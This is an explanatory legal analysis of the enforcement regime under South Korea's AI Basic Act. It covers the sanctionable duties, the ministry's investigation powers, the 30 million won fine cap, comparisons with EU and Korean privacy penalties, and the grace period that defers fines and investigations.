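# Penalties, Fines and the Grace Period under South Korea's AI Basic Act

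## What the Act requires and who must comply

The AI Basic Act, called the AI Framework Act in some English translations, is South Korea's framework law on artificial intelligence. Much of it promotes AI through money and infrastructure for research, training data, data centres and start-ups. A smaller part places duties on companies that develop AI or sell products and services that run on it. The Ministry of Science and ICT ("the ministry") enforces these duties and can investigate companies, order them to correct breaches and fine them up to 30 million won (about US$20,000), though it is holding back fines and most investigations for at least the first year. Unlike the European Union's AI Act, the Korean law does not ban any use of AI outright.

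### Timeline and amendments

The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024. Its members had proposed 20 AI bills since June, and a subcommittee merged them into one text in November, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's early analysis, *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025 as Act No. 20676, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

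The ministry used the year in between to prepare the Enforcement Decree, the presidential decree that supplies the thresholds, exceptions and procedures the Act leaves open. Companies could read drafts from September 2025 onward, but the government promulgated the final decree only on 21 January 2026, the day before it took effect. When the bill passed, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) called this preparatory year a grace period. The phrase now usually means the period after the Act took effect in which fines and investigations are deferred.

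By then the Assembly had already amended the law. On 30 December 2025 it approved a revision that combined nine bills, according to MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025). Most of that revision (Act No. 21311) took effect with the main Act in January. The rest needed further detail in the decree and took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a Korean law firm's note on the decree changes, the July provisions cover preference for AI products in public procurement, help with the cost of AI services for groups such as disabled people and jobseekers, venture funding, and rules for setting up AI research institutes.

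None of this appears to have altered Articles 40 to 43, which cover investigations and sanctions. In the current English text from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), the new articles are all in the chapter on developing the industry, and the enforcement articles remain in place at the end. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a law firm's guide that covers the July 2026 changes, describes the same power to order corrections, grounds for a fine and 30 million won ceiling that the Future of Privacy Forum found in the original Act. Commentary on sanctions from 2025 is therefore still usable unless it depends on details that the decree settled later.

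### The duties that the ministry can enforce

The duties fall on AI business operators, which include developers, who build AI and provide it to others, and businesses that offer products or services using a developer's AI. One company can be both, and public bodies can also be operators. Article 4 extends the Act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, and exempts AI used only for national defence or security.

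An operator's duties depend on the kind of AI it provides. The Act has rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video), high-impact AI (systems in listed fields that may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights) and a small class of very large models. A company whose AI fits none of these categories has few duties under the Act.

Article 31 sets two transparency duties. Operators must tell users in advance that a product or service runs on generative or high-impact AI, and they must label the output itself as AI-made. A line in the terms of service or an on-screen message is enough for the advance notice. The label may be visible or machine-readable, such as a watermark, but on deepfakes (sounds, images or video that are hard to tell from reality) people must be able to recognise it plainly. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) lists two exceptions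 that can lift either duty in whole or in part: when the use of AI is obvious, and when the operator uses the AI only for its own internal business.

Article 32 requires safety measures for the largest models. The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, run a system for managing them and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the ministry. The decree applies this only to models that were trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), use state-of-the-art technology, and could have widespread and significant effects on basic rights. The 10^26 figure is the total for training, though some English summaries mistakenly add "per second", which would make it a measure of hardware speed. The EU's corresponding threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25.

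Article 33 obliges an operator to check, before it offers a product, whether the AI in it is high-impact. If unsure, it can ask the ministry for confirmation. The list of fields is in Article 2. In CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, it names ten:

- energy supply
- drinking water
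- health care services
- medical devices
- nuclear safety
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations
- judgements that weigh heavily on a person's rights, such as hiring and loan decisions
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as eligibility checks
- the assessment of school pupils

The government can add fields by decree. A system qualifies only if it is in a listed field and is capable of significantly affecting life, safety or basic rights. The ministry's guidelines give separate criteria for judging that effect in each sector.

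Article 34, the most demanding provision in the Act, applies to high-impact systems. The operator must have a risk management plan, a plan for explaining the system's results as far as technically possible, measures to protect users, and human supervision, and it must keep documents proving all of this for five years. It must also publish the main points and the supervisor's name and contact details, though it may leave out trade secrets. These duties apply to both developers and the businesses that use their AI. A business that has not materially changed the AI may adopt the developer's measures for risk management, explanation and user protection, but it remains responsible for human supervision and record-keeping.

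Much of this detail comes from the guidelines, not from the Act or the decree. Andrew Eichen, in an article for the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, points out that the guidelines are interpretive and not legally binding. When an operator asks the ministry whether its system is high-impact, the answer is also non-binding administrative guidance, and a court could disagree with it. Departing from the guidelines is not in itself a violation of the law, and following them gives a company good protection against the ministry but no guarantee in court.

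Article 36 requires foreign operators with no address or place of business in Korea to appoint a domestic representative if they exceed certain size thresholds. The representative submits safety results to the ministry, applies for confirmation of high-impact status and supports the Article 34 measures. The foreign operator remains liable because, as the legal publisher Chambers notes, the law treats a representative's violations as the operator's own.

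### Provisions that only ask for effort

Under Article 35, operators "shall endeavor" to carry out an impact assessment, which identifies whose basic rights a high-impact AI system could affect, how, and what can be done about it. There is no fine for failing to do one, but operators have a commercial incentive because public bodies buying high-impact AI must give priority to products that have been assessed.

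Other parts of the Act are even less binding, such as its provisions for national AI ethics principles, private ethics committees and voluntary certification. Article 3 gives people affected by AI a right to ask for a clear explanation of the logic behind a result, where technically and reasonably feasible. But this right is among the Act's basic principles, and DLA Piper's list of breaches that can lead to an investigation, an order or a fine does not include it. In practice, the enforceable version is the explanation plan under Article 34, which covers only high-impact AI.

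### Operators and users: the hiring example

Suppose a software firm in Seoul uses another company's general-purpose language model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. A retail chain buys the tool and uses it to decide whom to interview.

The software firm is an AI business operator. Hiring is one of the listed fields, so the firm has to check whether its tool is high-impact and, if it is, give advance notice and take all the Article 34 measures. Eichen reports that under the guidelines, a business that integrates a general-purpose model into a high-impact system becomes a developer itself, so the firm would probably have a developer's duties in addition to those it already has.

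The retail chain is a user, which the Act defines as someone who receives an AI product or service. Shin & Kim place users outside the Act's regulatory scope. The ministry reads the category broadly. Sangeun Lee (2025) found in *S. Korea*, a report on the draft decree for the Korean newspaper Hankyung, that hospitals using AI in diagnosis, companies using it in hiring and banks using it to assess loans all counted as users, with no duty even to explain what they were doing.

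The software firm must notify its user, which is the retail chain rather than the applicant, and the Act does not require the chain to pass the information on. An applicant whom the tool ranks last may never learn that it exists. Lee lists the absence of duties for organisations like the chain among the three main criticisms of the draft decree. This gap also limits what fines of any size could achieve, because the organisation that decides on the applicant has no duty that it could be fined for breaching.

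It is less clear whether the Act covers some employers. *Understanding South Korea's New AI Law*, Daniel Rhim's briefing for multinational employers, warns that the Act may cover an employer that develops AI, provides AI-enabled services, or deploys tools that materially affect people's rights. Development and provision fit the statutory definition. For example, a parent company that builds its own screening system and supplies it to its Korean subsidiaries looks much like a developer. Including employers that only deploy AI goes further than the ministry's reading, and is better read as a lawyer's caution than as a description of whom the Act currently covers.

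Whether the software firm must comply with Article 34 can also depend partly on the retail chain. Under the guidelines, a system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority really reviews its output and makes the final decision, but it is more likely to be high-impact if the review is only a formality. The retail chain's managers do this review, and the software firm may have little way of knowing how carefully they read the rankings.

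### Three kinds of sanction in Korean law

English accounts of Korean law use "fine" for several kinds of sanction, which differ greatly in severity.

An authority imposes an administrative fine (*gwataeryo*) for breach of a regulatory duty, typically a duty such as notifying or filing. The fine is not a criminal punishment and leaves no criminal record. The statute normally sets the maximum in won, so large and small companies face the same maximum. A general statute, the Act on the Regulation of Violations of Public Order, governs the procedure. The authority must first give the company a chance to comment. If the company objects within 60 days of receiving the fine, the fine loses its effect and a court decides the matter.

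An authority can also impose a penalty surcharge (*gwajinggeum*) without a criminal trial. The surcharge exists largely to take away what a company gained from a breach, and statutes often set the maximum as a percentage of turnover, so it can be very large. Korea's data protection law provides for both surcharges and administrative fines. In August 2025 the Personal Information Protection Commission imposed both on SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile carrier, over a leak of customer data. The surcharge was about 134.8 billion won, and the administrative fine was 9.6 million won.

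A criminal punishment requires a prosecution and a conviction. It may be imprisonment or a criminal fine (*beolgeum*), and it leaves a criminal record. A criminal fine can worry executives more than a larger surcharge because individuals can be convicted as well as companies.

The AI Basic Act relies on administrative fines under Article 43 to penalize companies that breach the duties described above. It contains no article on penalty surcharges, so the maximum fine does not rise with a company's turnover. Article 42 covers criminal penalties, but the sanctions that Shin & Kim list against operators are all based on Article 40 or Article 43. Article 40 authorizes corrective orders, and a company that receives one pays nothing unless it fails to comply.

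## How the ministry investigates and orders corrections

Article 40 allows, but does not require, the ministry to demand materials from an AI business operator, send officials to its premises and order it to stop or correct a breach.

### What can start an inquiry

The ministry can open a fact-finding investigation when it discovers or suspects a breach, or when it receives a report or complaint about one, according to Shin & Kim. Officials who find an unlabelled deepfake can therefore investigate without waiting for a complaint. *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*, an April 2025 article in the Korean business newspaper Asia Economy, says the government can investigate only after a report. This is probably an error in the English translation, because the sentence explains why companies feared the power, and their fear makes more sense if a report alone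 is enough to start an investigation.

The power does not cover every duty in the Act. BSA's *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」 시행령(안)에 관한 의견서* (2025), comments on the draft decree from a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, lists the provisions it applies to:

- labelling of AI output, including deepfakes (Article 31(2) and (3))
- safety measures for the largest models, and submission of the results (Article 32(1) and (2))
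- measures for high-impact AI (Article 34(1))

The list does not include the duty to give advance notice under Article 31(1), although the ministry can fine a company for failing to give it. The list also omits the duty to check whether a system is high-impact. However, a company that skips this check on a hiring tool will probably also lack the measures required by Article 34, and the ministry can still investigate that failure.

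Operators of the largest models must send the ministry their safety results, so it does not have to wait for complaints. Under the draft guidelines of September 2025, they would do so every year and within a month of noticing a new risk. A submission that is late or lacks detail could itself give the ministry grounds for suspicion. BSA's earlier *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」 하위법령 및 가이드라인(안) 의견서* (2025) asked that companies instead keep the documents themselves and hand them over only once the ministry was investigating actual harm.

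### Demands, visits and orders

The ministry can require the company to hand over materials relevant to the suspected breach. For a provider of high-impact AI, the obvious ones are its Article 34 records.

Officials can also visit the company's offices and examine its ledgers and documents. BSA warns that, under this power, a single complaint could force a company to open a data centre or research laboratory in Korea, and all the information in it, to inspection. BSA wanted officials to get a court's permission before any visit, but the draft decree did not require this.

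The ministry can then issue a suspension or corrective order "where necessary", in DLA Piper's words. A company can avoid a fine by complying, but compliance can also be expensive. If a start-up has only one product and can stop a breach only by taking it offline, it could lose far more than the maximum fine.

### When the ministry may decline to investigate

The draft decree let the ministry decline to investigate if it already had enough material or evidence about the suspected breach. The ministry could also decline if it judged that a complaint had an improper purpose, such as pursuing a private interest or obstructing officials' work.

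A company gains little when the ministry skips an inquiry because it thinks it already has enough evidence. The company avoids the disruption, but that evidence may well count against it.

The exception for improper complaints, as quoted by BSA, allows the ministry to decline to investigate but does not require it to, although BSA at one point describes it as a bar on investigating. Officials could therefore investigate a complaint even if they concluded that it came from a vindictive competitor, because the breach might still be real.

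The Ministry of Science and ICT kept the same wording for the exceptions in its September and November drafts, even though BSA had asked in October for clear criteria and a procedure for contesting decisions. The ministry's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the press release that opened the public comment period on 12 November, covers the exceptions in one line. Comments closed on 22 December, a month before the government promulgated the final decree. The government could have revised the exceptions in that time, so the November draft is good evidence of what the ministry intended but weaker evidence of what the decree now provides.

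### From complaint to order: an unlabelled video

Suppose a start-up in Seoul runs an app that generates short videos from written descriptions and shows them in a public feed. One unlabeled video looks like real footage of a fire at a railway station, and a viewer complains to the ministry.

Officials would need to establish that the start-up is an AI business operator, which it is because it offers a service that generates video. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), a note on the content industry, classes people who merely use AI output in their own content as users. A complaint against a film-maker who produced the same clip with OpenAI's video generator Sora and posted it would therefore fail.

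The start-up's clip falls under the stricter labelling rule for deepfakes in Article 31(3), so an invisible watermark in the file would not be enough. The ministry can investigate breaches of this provision, among others.

If the complainant works for a rival app, the ministry could decline to investigate, but the complainant's motive has little bearing on whether the complaint is true, since anyone can look at the feed and see that the label is missing. A saved copy of the clip would not be enough evidence, because it would show that the label was missing but not that AI made the video or that the start-up was at fault. Someone could have cropped the label out and uploaded the clip again.

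The ministry would therefore probably ask for the app's record of generating the clip and an explanation of how it adds labels. If the answers did not settle the matter, officials could visit the office and examine the records. If they found that the app labels downloaded videos but not those in the feed, the ministry could order the start-up to label or remove the clip, and to change the app so that realistic videos in the feed carry a label. The case would end there if the start-up complied. At present, a complaint like this would probably not get that far, because the ministry has generally deferred investigations since January 2026, except in exceptional cases.

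Asia Economy reported that start-ups raised a harder version of this case with the ministry in April 2025. In their example, an AI video-editing company labels its output and supplies it to a film producer, who removes the label before release. The start-ups feared that the editing company would still be fully liable, while the producer would have no duty to tell the audience anything. If the producer counts as a user, the ministry cannot order it to restore the label. An investigation could still establish who removed it, which would be important for the editing company. The start-ups wanted the labelling duty to fall on the service provider closest to the end user, while BSA wanted it to fall on whoever publishes or distributes the content.

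### How the clause entered the bill

The ministry added Article 40 on 21 November 2024, the same day that a subcommittee of the National Assembly's science and ICT committee approved the bill, according to Asia Economy's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed*. The ministry told lawmakers that it needed the investigative power to deal with problems such as deepfake crimes, and they reportedly passed the article without much discussion. The five-hour meeting also covered bills on mobile phone distribution and digital inclusion. Lawmakers had discussed the AI legislation only once before, on 3 September.

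One lawmaker's aide, speaking anonymously, complained that the state could now investigate companies whenever it wanted, even though the law was meant to promote the industry. Civic groups also thought the process too hasty, but they objected that the bill contained no sanctions for AI that harms human dignity, peace or safety. The haste was partly due to workload, since the committee had spent the previous three days on a confirmation hearing for the president of KBS, a public broadcaster, and some lawmakers' offices prepared for the subcommittee overnight.

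The law review article *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes this as a standing problem. Disputes over broadcasting dominate the committee's work. Eleven of its 20 members were former journalists, and only three had a background in science or technology. Later stages did little to slow the bill. On 17 December, the chairman of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee said that the Assembly should pass the bill first and amend anything incomplete later.

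The ministry cannot enforce any of these duties without some way to check whether companies comply, which is a better reason for this power than deepfake crime. Article 40 applies to operators, and a person who uses an AI tool to make a criminal deepfake is normally a user. The ministry can check whether the company behind the tool labels its output. Labels may help viewers recognise a fake, but they do not identify or punish the person who made it. The power also covers high-impact AI in areas such as hiring and health care, which have little to do with deepfakes. The need for enforcement justifies a power to investigate, but it does not settle how much suspicion the ministry should need before using it, a question start-ups raised after the Act passed.

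### The start-ups' objection

At the April 2025 meeting, a start-up representative said that a malicious complaint would force a company to divert staff and time to the investigation. Large corporations have legal teams to handle this, but the representative said the process alone could destroy a start-up without one. The ministry replied that the decree might allow exceptions. Another participant answered that exceptions without criteria would let officials interpret them arbitrarily.

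The ministry published its proposed exceptions in September. Asia Economy's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reports that officials were asked what "sufficient evidence" meant and who would decide whether a complaint was legitimate. They cited two existing laws, the Administrative Investigation Act and the Civil Petition Processing Act, and argued that relying on them would minimize the risk of abuse. In December, BSA was still asking for specific criteria and a way to contest decisions.

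At a parliamentary audit on 29 October, Democratic Party lawmaker Hwang Jeonga proposed suspending both investigations and fines for start-ups for about three years, according to Asia Economy's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon*. Bae Kyunghoon, the vice prime minister and science minister, acknowledged that start-ups felt significant pressure over investigations and said the government was considering a grace period for investigations. This would go further than the September plan, under which the ministry would have deferred fines but continued to investigate and issue corrective orders.

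If the final decree kept the November wording, it only partly addresses the objection. Officials have a clear legal basis for dropping a malicious complaint, which helps a small company that can show them the complaint is malicious. But they do not have to drop it, and the draft gave the company no procedure for challenging their decision. The two general laws probably help with procedure more than with substance. Neither was written for AI, so a company is unlikely to learn from them how much evidence the ministry needs to conclude that, say, a hiring tool lacks proper human supervision.

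The ministry presumably means the exception for private interests to cover bad-faith complaints, but if it reads the exception broadly, it could turn away the people with the most reason to complain. A woman who finds a realistic fake video of herself has a private interest in complaining, and so does a patient who suspects that a diagnostic system is unsafe.

However, the start-ups made their prediction nine months before the Act took effect, so it was untested. Answering questions about one video need not take a company long, though an inspection of a whole risk management system would be a much heavier burden. BSA's proposal that the ministry should need reasonable grounds to believe a breach has occurred seems sensible, since it would screen out bare accusations and still let officials follow up credible complaints. BSA's objection that an inquiry can begin without proof of a breach or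 harm is less convincing, because the purpose of an inquiry is to find out whether there was a breach.

For now, a small company's main protection is the ministry's policy of rarely investigating anyone. The ministry can end that policy without changing the Act or the decree, and start-ups would then have to rely on the exceptions.

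## Which breaches are punished, and how heavily

Article 43 allows the ministry to fine a company for only three breaches: failing to give advance notice, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and disobeying a suspension or corrective order. The maximum fine for each is 30 million won. For the other duties it can enforce, the ministry must first issue an order.

| Breach | First sanction | Maximum fine |
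|---|---|---|
| No advance notice that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI (Article 31(1)) | Administrative fine | 30 million won |
| No domestic representative (Article 36(1)) | Administrative fine | 30 million won |
| Disobeying a suspension or corrective order (Article 40(3)) | Administrative fine | 30 million won |
| No label on AI output, including deepfakes (Article 31(2) and (3)) | Corrective order | 30 million won if the company disobeys |
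| No safety measures for the largest models, or no results submitted (Article 32) | Corrective order | 30 million won if the company disobeys |
| No risk management, human supervision or other measures for high-impact AI (Article 34(1)) | Corrective order | 30 million won if the company disobeys |
| No check on whether a system is high-impact (Article 33(1)) | Probably none by itself | None |
| No impact assessment (Article 35) | None | None |

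The entry for Article 33 is uncertain because Shin & Kim give a corrective order as the sanction for Articles 33 to 35 as a group, while BSA's list of provisions the ministry can investigate includes only Article 34. Park confirms that skipping an impact assessment leads to neither an order nor a fine.

Breaches of the most demanding duties carry a milder first sanction. The ministry can fine a chatbot company immediately for leaving one sentence out of its terms of service, but it cannot fine a company for selling a high-impact system without human supervision until the company has ignored an order. One likely reason is that officials can easily tell whether a notice or a representative exists, but must judge whether a risk management plan is good enough. This does not explain the rule for labels very well, since a missing label is about as easy to spot as a missing notice.

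### Two common misreadings

The ministry can fine a foreign company for not having a required representative without first ordering it to appoint one. Some summaries imply that companies are fined only for disobeying orders. Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act*, a guide for Korean start-ups, describes the power to issue orders and the fine for disobeying them, but mentions no other grounds for a fine. A foreign company that relied on this guide might wait for an order before appointing a representative.

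A company that leaves out a label can be fined only if it ignores an order to add one. Other summaries say companies can be fined as soon as they leave out a label. PYMNTS, a payments news site, cited Reuters in reporting that failing to label generative AI could lead to a penalty of up to 30 million won. The confusion probably arises because Article 31 covers both advance notice and labelling, and many summaries treat them as one transparency duty.

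### Refusing an inspection

*South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), an overview by the US law firm Cooley, lists refusing a government inspection among the breaches that carry a fine of up to 30 million won. This appears to be a mistake, because refusal is not one of the three items in Article 43(1). *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025), by the Korean law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, names the same three breaches as the table but introduces them with "such as", which leaves open whether there are others. *Korea AI Basic Act 2026 January Guide*, by the Japanese training company TIMEWELL, says more explicitly that only three types of violation carry fines.

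A company that turns inspectors away still takes a risk. If the ministry has other evidence, it can order the company to correct the suspected breach and fine it for disobeying. The general statute on administrative fines also lets officials inspect a business they reasonably suspect of a finable breach, and sets a fine of up to 5 million won for refusing. This statute could apply to a suspected failure to give advance notice, but probably not to a missing label, which carries no fine until the company disobeys an order.

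Lawmakers have been considering a similar problem in privacy law. *Penalties for obstructing personal data breach probes, stronger sanctions for collusion* (The Korea Herald, October 2026) reported that Democratic Party lawmaker Park Min-kyu had proposed an amendment to the Personal Information Protection Act, which it placed under the heading of penalties for obstructing investigations.

### How much a company would actually pay

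The maximum fine is 30 million won, and Article 43 leaves the scale below it to the Enforcement Decree. Shin & Kim and Bae, Kim & Lee give only the maximum, not the amounts for first and repeat breaches. Korean decrees commonly set a lower amount for a first breach, raise it for repeats within a fixed period, and let officials reduce it if the breach was minor or the company corrected it quickly. If the AI decree follows this pattern, a first fine would be well below 30 million won.

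Under the general statute on administrative fines, an authority cannot fine a company that acted without intent or negligence. It can also reduce a fine by up to 20%, for example from 30 million won to 24 million, if a company pays before the deadline for commenting on the proposed fine.

The statute also lets an authority fine each breach separately. For example, a foreign chatbot company with two million daily users in Korea and no office there might give no advance notice, appoint no representative and fail to label its output. The ministry could fine it up to 60 million won for the first two breaches and order it to add labels. If it ignored the order, the total could reach 90 million won (about US$60,000).

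### Which foreign companies need a representative

A foreign operator without a Korean office must appoint a representative if it meets any one of these tests:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about US$660 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about US$6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year
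- an earlier fine for disobeying a suspension or corrective order

The total revenue test counts revenue from business unrelated to AI, so a large foreign manufacturer with a small AI product in Korea could meet it.

Sources differ on which earlier fines trigger the duty to appoint a representative. Park counts any administrative fine under the Act, but Shin & Kim and the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, count only fines for disobeying an order. Under the narrower reading, a small foreign app fined for a missing notice would not need a representative, but one fined for ignoring a labelling order would, however few users it had. The ministry could fine the second app again if it failed to appoint a representative.

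### The criminal offence in Article 42

Article 42 punishes people who disclose confidential information learned through their official duties. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, according to DataGuidance, a legal information service that summarised the bill in December 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* gives a maximum fine of 30 million won for Articles 42 and 43 together, which suggests that a court could impose a criminal fine of up to that amount under Article 42.

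Park groups this article with the provisions on public institutions, such as the presidential council on AI strategy, rather than with the duties of companies. It appears to cover people like a council member who leaks a company's trade secrets. Executives do not risk prison or a criminal record under this article if their company fails to label a video, or even ignores an order to do so, because neither breach discloses an official secret. They could still be prosecuted under other laws, for example if they used AI to commit fraud.

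This fits the usual approach to drafting Korean laws. The government's drafting manual describes penalties in general as a supplementary last resort for making a law effective.

### Is the cap too low?

South Korea's maximum fine of 30 million won is 0.003% of revenue for a company that earns 1 trillion won a year. The Future of Privacy Forum contrasts this maximum with those in the EU AI Act, which range from 1% to 7% of worldwide turnover, or from 7.5 million to 35 million euros. The EU's 3% tier is the closest comparison because it covers most duties on high-risk AI and transparency. It would allow a fine of 30 billion won against the same company, a thousand times the Korean maximum. Lee Na-yeon and Nam Hyuk-woo (2026) reported in *EU AI법 집행 본격화* that the EU's transparency duties and its powers to sanction providers of general-purpose models took effect in August.

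For very small companies, the Korean maximum can exceed the EU's. The EU caps fines for small businesses at the percentage of revenue or the fixed amount, whichever is lower. At the 3% tier, a start-up with revenue of 500 million won would face at most 15 million won, half the Korean maximum. The Korean maximum is higher at this tier for any company with revenue below 1 billion won. Because the Korean cap is flat, it is a larger share of revenue for smaller companies.

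The AI Basic Act's maximum fine of 30 million won looks low next to the penalties in Korea's own privacy law. Since September 2026, the privacy law has allowed surcharges of up to 10% of turnover in the most serious cases, or 100 billion won for a company with revenue of 1 trillion won. In the SK Telecom case, the surcharge was about 4,500 times the AI Basic Act's maximum fine. But the administrative fine in that case was only 9.6 million won, so 30 million won is not unusually low for that type of penalty in Korea. The AI Basic Act is weaker mainly because it has no surcharge. An AI company that mishandles personal data can still face one under the privacy law.

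The cap on fines weakens deterrence most for developers of the largest models. Park noted in 2026 that no Korean model had reached the threshold of 10^26 operations and that only a few American models probably had. Article 32 therefore applies to companies that can afford enormous training runs, and a fine of US$20,000 is trivial to them.

### Could orders and publicity deter where the fine does not?

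The government replies that it wants companies to correct breaches rather than pay fines. KoreaTechDesk, a start-up news site, reported that Bae Kyunghoon did not intend the Act as a punitive tool. TIMEWELL reaches a similar view from the size of the fine, which it advises readers to treat as "behavioral guidance, not deterrence".

An AI service that earns 10 billion won a year, enough to require a foreign operator to appoint a representative, takes in about 27 million won a day. An order suspending it for two days would cost it more in lost revenue than the maximum fine. A company that expects the ministry to issue such orders has a good reason to comply beforehand.

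The Act's fine for ignoring a suspension order is also 30 million won, which a company that kept the service running could earn back in little more than a day. Most companies with staff, customers and government contracts in Korea would probably not defy the ministry so openly. The threat of suspension is less credible against a foreign company with none of these, although officials could at least contact its representative.

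Repeated orders would help only a little. The penalties chapter in the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) translation contains only Articles 42 and 43, and neither provides for a daily penalty that accumulates until the company complies. The ministry could perhaps issue a new order each month and fine the company each time it disobeyed. Twelve maximum fines would total 360 million won, or 0.036% of the revenue of a company that takes in 1 trillion won. The company might also argue in court that the orders all concerned one continuing breach.

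Publicity may be the stronger deterrent for a well-known company, though it would do little to deter an obscure one. In *New sweeping AI law leaves tech industry unsure, unprepared* (2025), an industry official said that a government investigation could directly damage trust in a brand, and that suspending fines did little to ease this concern. The official had an interest in less enforcement and may have exaggerated, but a bank or hospital could plausibly hesitate to buy a system whose maker was under investigation. The damage depends on people hearing about the case, however, and Shin & Kim's list of sanctions does not include publishing offenders' names.

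Orders can therefore be largely effective against companies that intend to stay in Korea and care about their reputation, but they are much less effective against a company willing to disobey them. The criticism of the cap is valid for that kind of company.

### Who escapes sanction altogether

Civil society groups, including Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers, and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, a civic watchdog, campaigned for EU-style bans on certain uses of AI. A higher cap on fines would not meet that demand. Park reports that the National Human Rights Commission largely sided with the groups. The day after the Act took effect, the groups issued a statement accusing it of ignoring citizens' safety and human rights.

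The EU, for example, bans most emotion recognition in workplaces. The AI Basic Act does not ban the practice, and the ministry classes a Korean employer that buys software marketed as reading its staff's emotions as a user, so it cannot fine the employer under the Act for using the software. For the same reasons, it cannot fine a hospital or a bank under the Act for relying too heavily on a diagnostic system or a credit-scoring tool. Other laws, including the privacy law, may still apply.

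According to Park, the ministry excluded these organisations because it worried about burdening every industry with AI regulation, and it moved duties that would naturally be theirs to developers and resellers. The government has also described the Act as a way to manage risk and denied that it overregulates. The worry is reasonable, since a duty on every business that uses AI could reach a great many small firms. But it does not explain why a large hospital or bank should have no duties at all, when it often has more control over how a system affects people than the company that built it.

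The ministry's interpretation is also open to challenge. The Act defines one kind of operator as a business that provides products or services "by use of" AI from a developer. Park argues that this wording fits organisations such as hospitals and employers better than developers and resellers, especially as lawmakers modelled the Act on the EU's. A court could agree, but the ministry decides whom to fine, so the question may never reach a court in a case about a fine unless the ministry changes its position.

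Few companies currently face the high-impact duties either. The ministry said in January 2026 that hardly any uses of AI qualified apart from self-driving cars at Level 4 or above, which can drive themselves under set conditions without a human ready to take over. The decree exempts self-driving cars, digital medical products, nuclear power facilities and self-navigating ships from some or all of the Article 34 measures if they comply with the laws for their own sectors. In these fields, other regulators will have to impose much of the punishment for unsafe AI.

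Lawmakers have proposed changes that would close part of the gap. Ahn Se-jun's *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (2026) covers nine amendment bills introduced between 22 June and 3 August. One would require public institutions to review security before using AI and to control its access to their systems. Another would classify AI as high-impact if it heavily influences job assignments, workloads and personnel management. This second bill would place new duties on the companies that sell such systems but not on the employers that use them, unless the ministry or the Assembly also changed who counts as an operator.

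## The grace period and what it suspends

Companies have had to comply with the Act since 22 January 2026, but the ministry has deferred fines and most investigations since that day. Koreans call this kind of arrangement *gyedo gigan*, which roughly means "guidance period". Korean authorities often use one when a new rule starts, so officials can explain the rule and warn people before punishing anyone.

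### How the deferral grew

The ministry announced the deferral in September 2025 with its first draft of the Enforcement Decree, but had not yet decided how long it would last. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer writing for the IAPP in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, quotes documents in which the ministry promised an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". At that stage the ministry planned to defer only fines, not investigations or orders.

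In November 2025, when the ministry opened the draft decree to public comment, it set a grace period of at least one year for fines. Two weeks earlier, Bae Kyunghoon had told lawmakers that the government was considering a pause on investigations too. On 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect, the ministry said it would defer both fines and investigations for at least a year. It would investigate only in exceptional cases involving deaths, rights violations or damage on a national scale.

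Extending the grace period to investigations made a large difference to companies with high-impact AI or very large models. The ministry cannot fine them for a missing safety measure until they disobey an order, and it will rarely have grounds for an order without investigating. They would have faced orders from the first day under the September plan, but the January policy leaves them with very little enforcement unless something goes badly wrong.

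| Part of the regime | Position during the grace period |
|---|---|
| Duties on AI business operators | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| Administrative fines | Deferred |
| Fact-finding investigations | Deferred, except after deaths, rights violations or national-scale damage |
| Corrective orders | Still possible, but unlikely without an investigation |
| Lawsuits by people who suffer harm | Unaffected |
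| Other laws, such as the privacy law | Unaffected |

"Rights violations" is the hardest exception to apply. Suppose a hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men. One rejected applicant's complaint would probably not trigger an investigation, but evidence that the tool had done this at hundreds of employers might. The ministry's short description does not set a threshold between these cases.

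It is also unclear whether an investigation under one of the exceptions could lead to a fine. The exceptions concern investigations, and the ministry deferred fines separately. If a company ignored an order after a fatal accident, the ministry would have a strong reason to fine it despite the deferral, and nothing in the Act would prevent the ministry from doing so.

### Does the deferral have a legal basis?

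The grace period appears to rest only on ministry policy. The Act took effect without a clause postponing its penalties, and the December 2025 amendment seems not to have changed the enforcement articles. The ministry also describes the grace period as having the same effect as a moratorium, which suggests that it is not a formal one.

Lee Kwang-wook (2026), a lawyer at the Korean firm Yoon & Yang, explains in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* that the EU instead amended its AI Act to postpone the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, until December 2027. A company selling a hiring tool in the EU does not yet have those duties, but in Korea it already has the duties in Article 34 and relies on the ministry's word that it will not be punished for failing to meet them.

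The ministry could, in principle, fine a company later for a breach during the grace period. The general statute on administrative fines gives an authority five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. A chatbot company that gave no advance notice in March 2026 but added one in April could be fined until April 2031.

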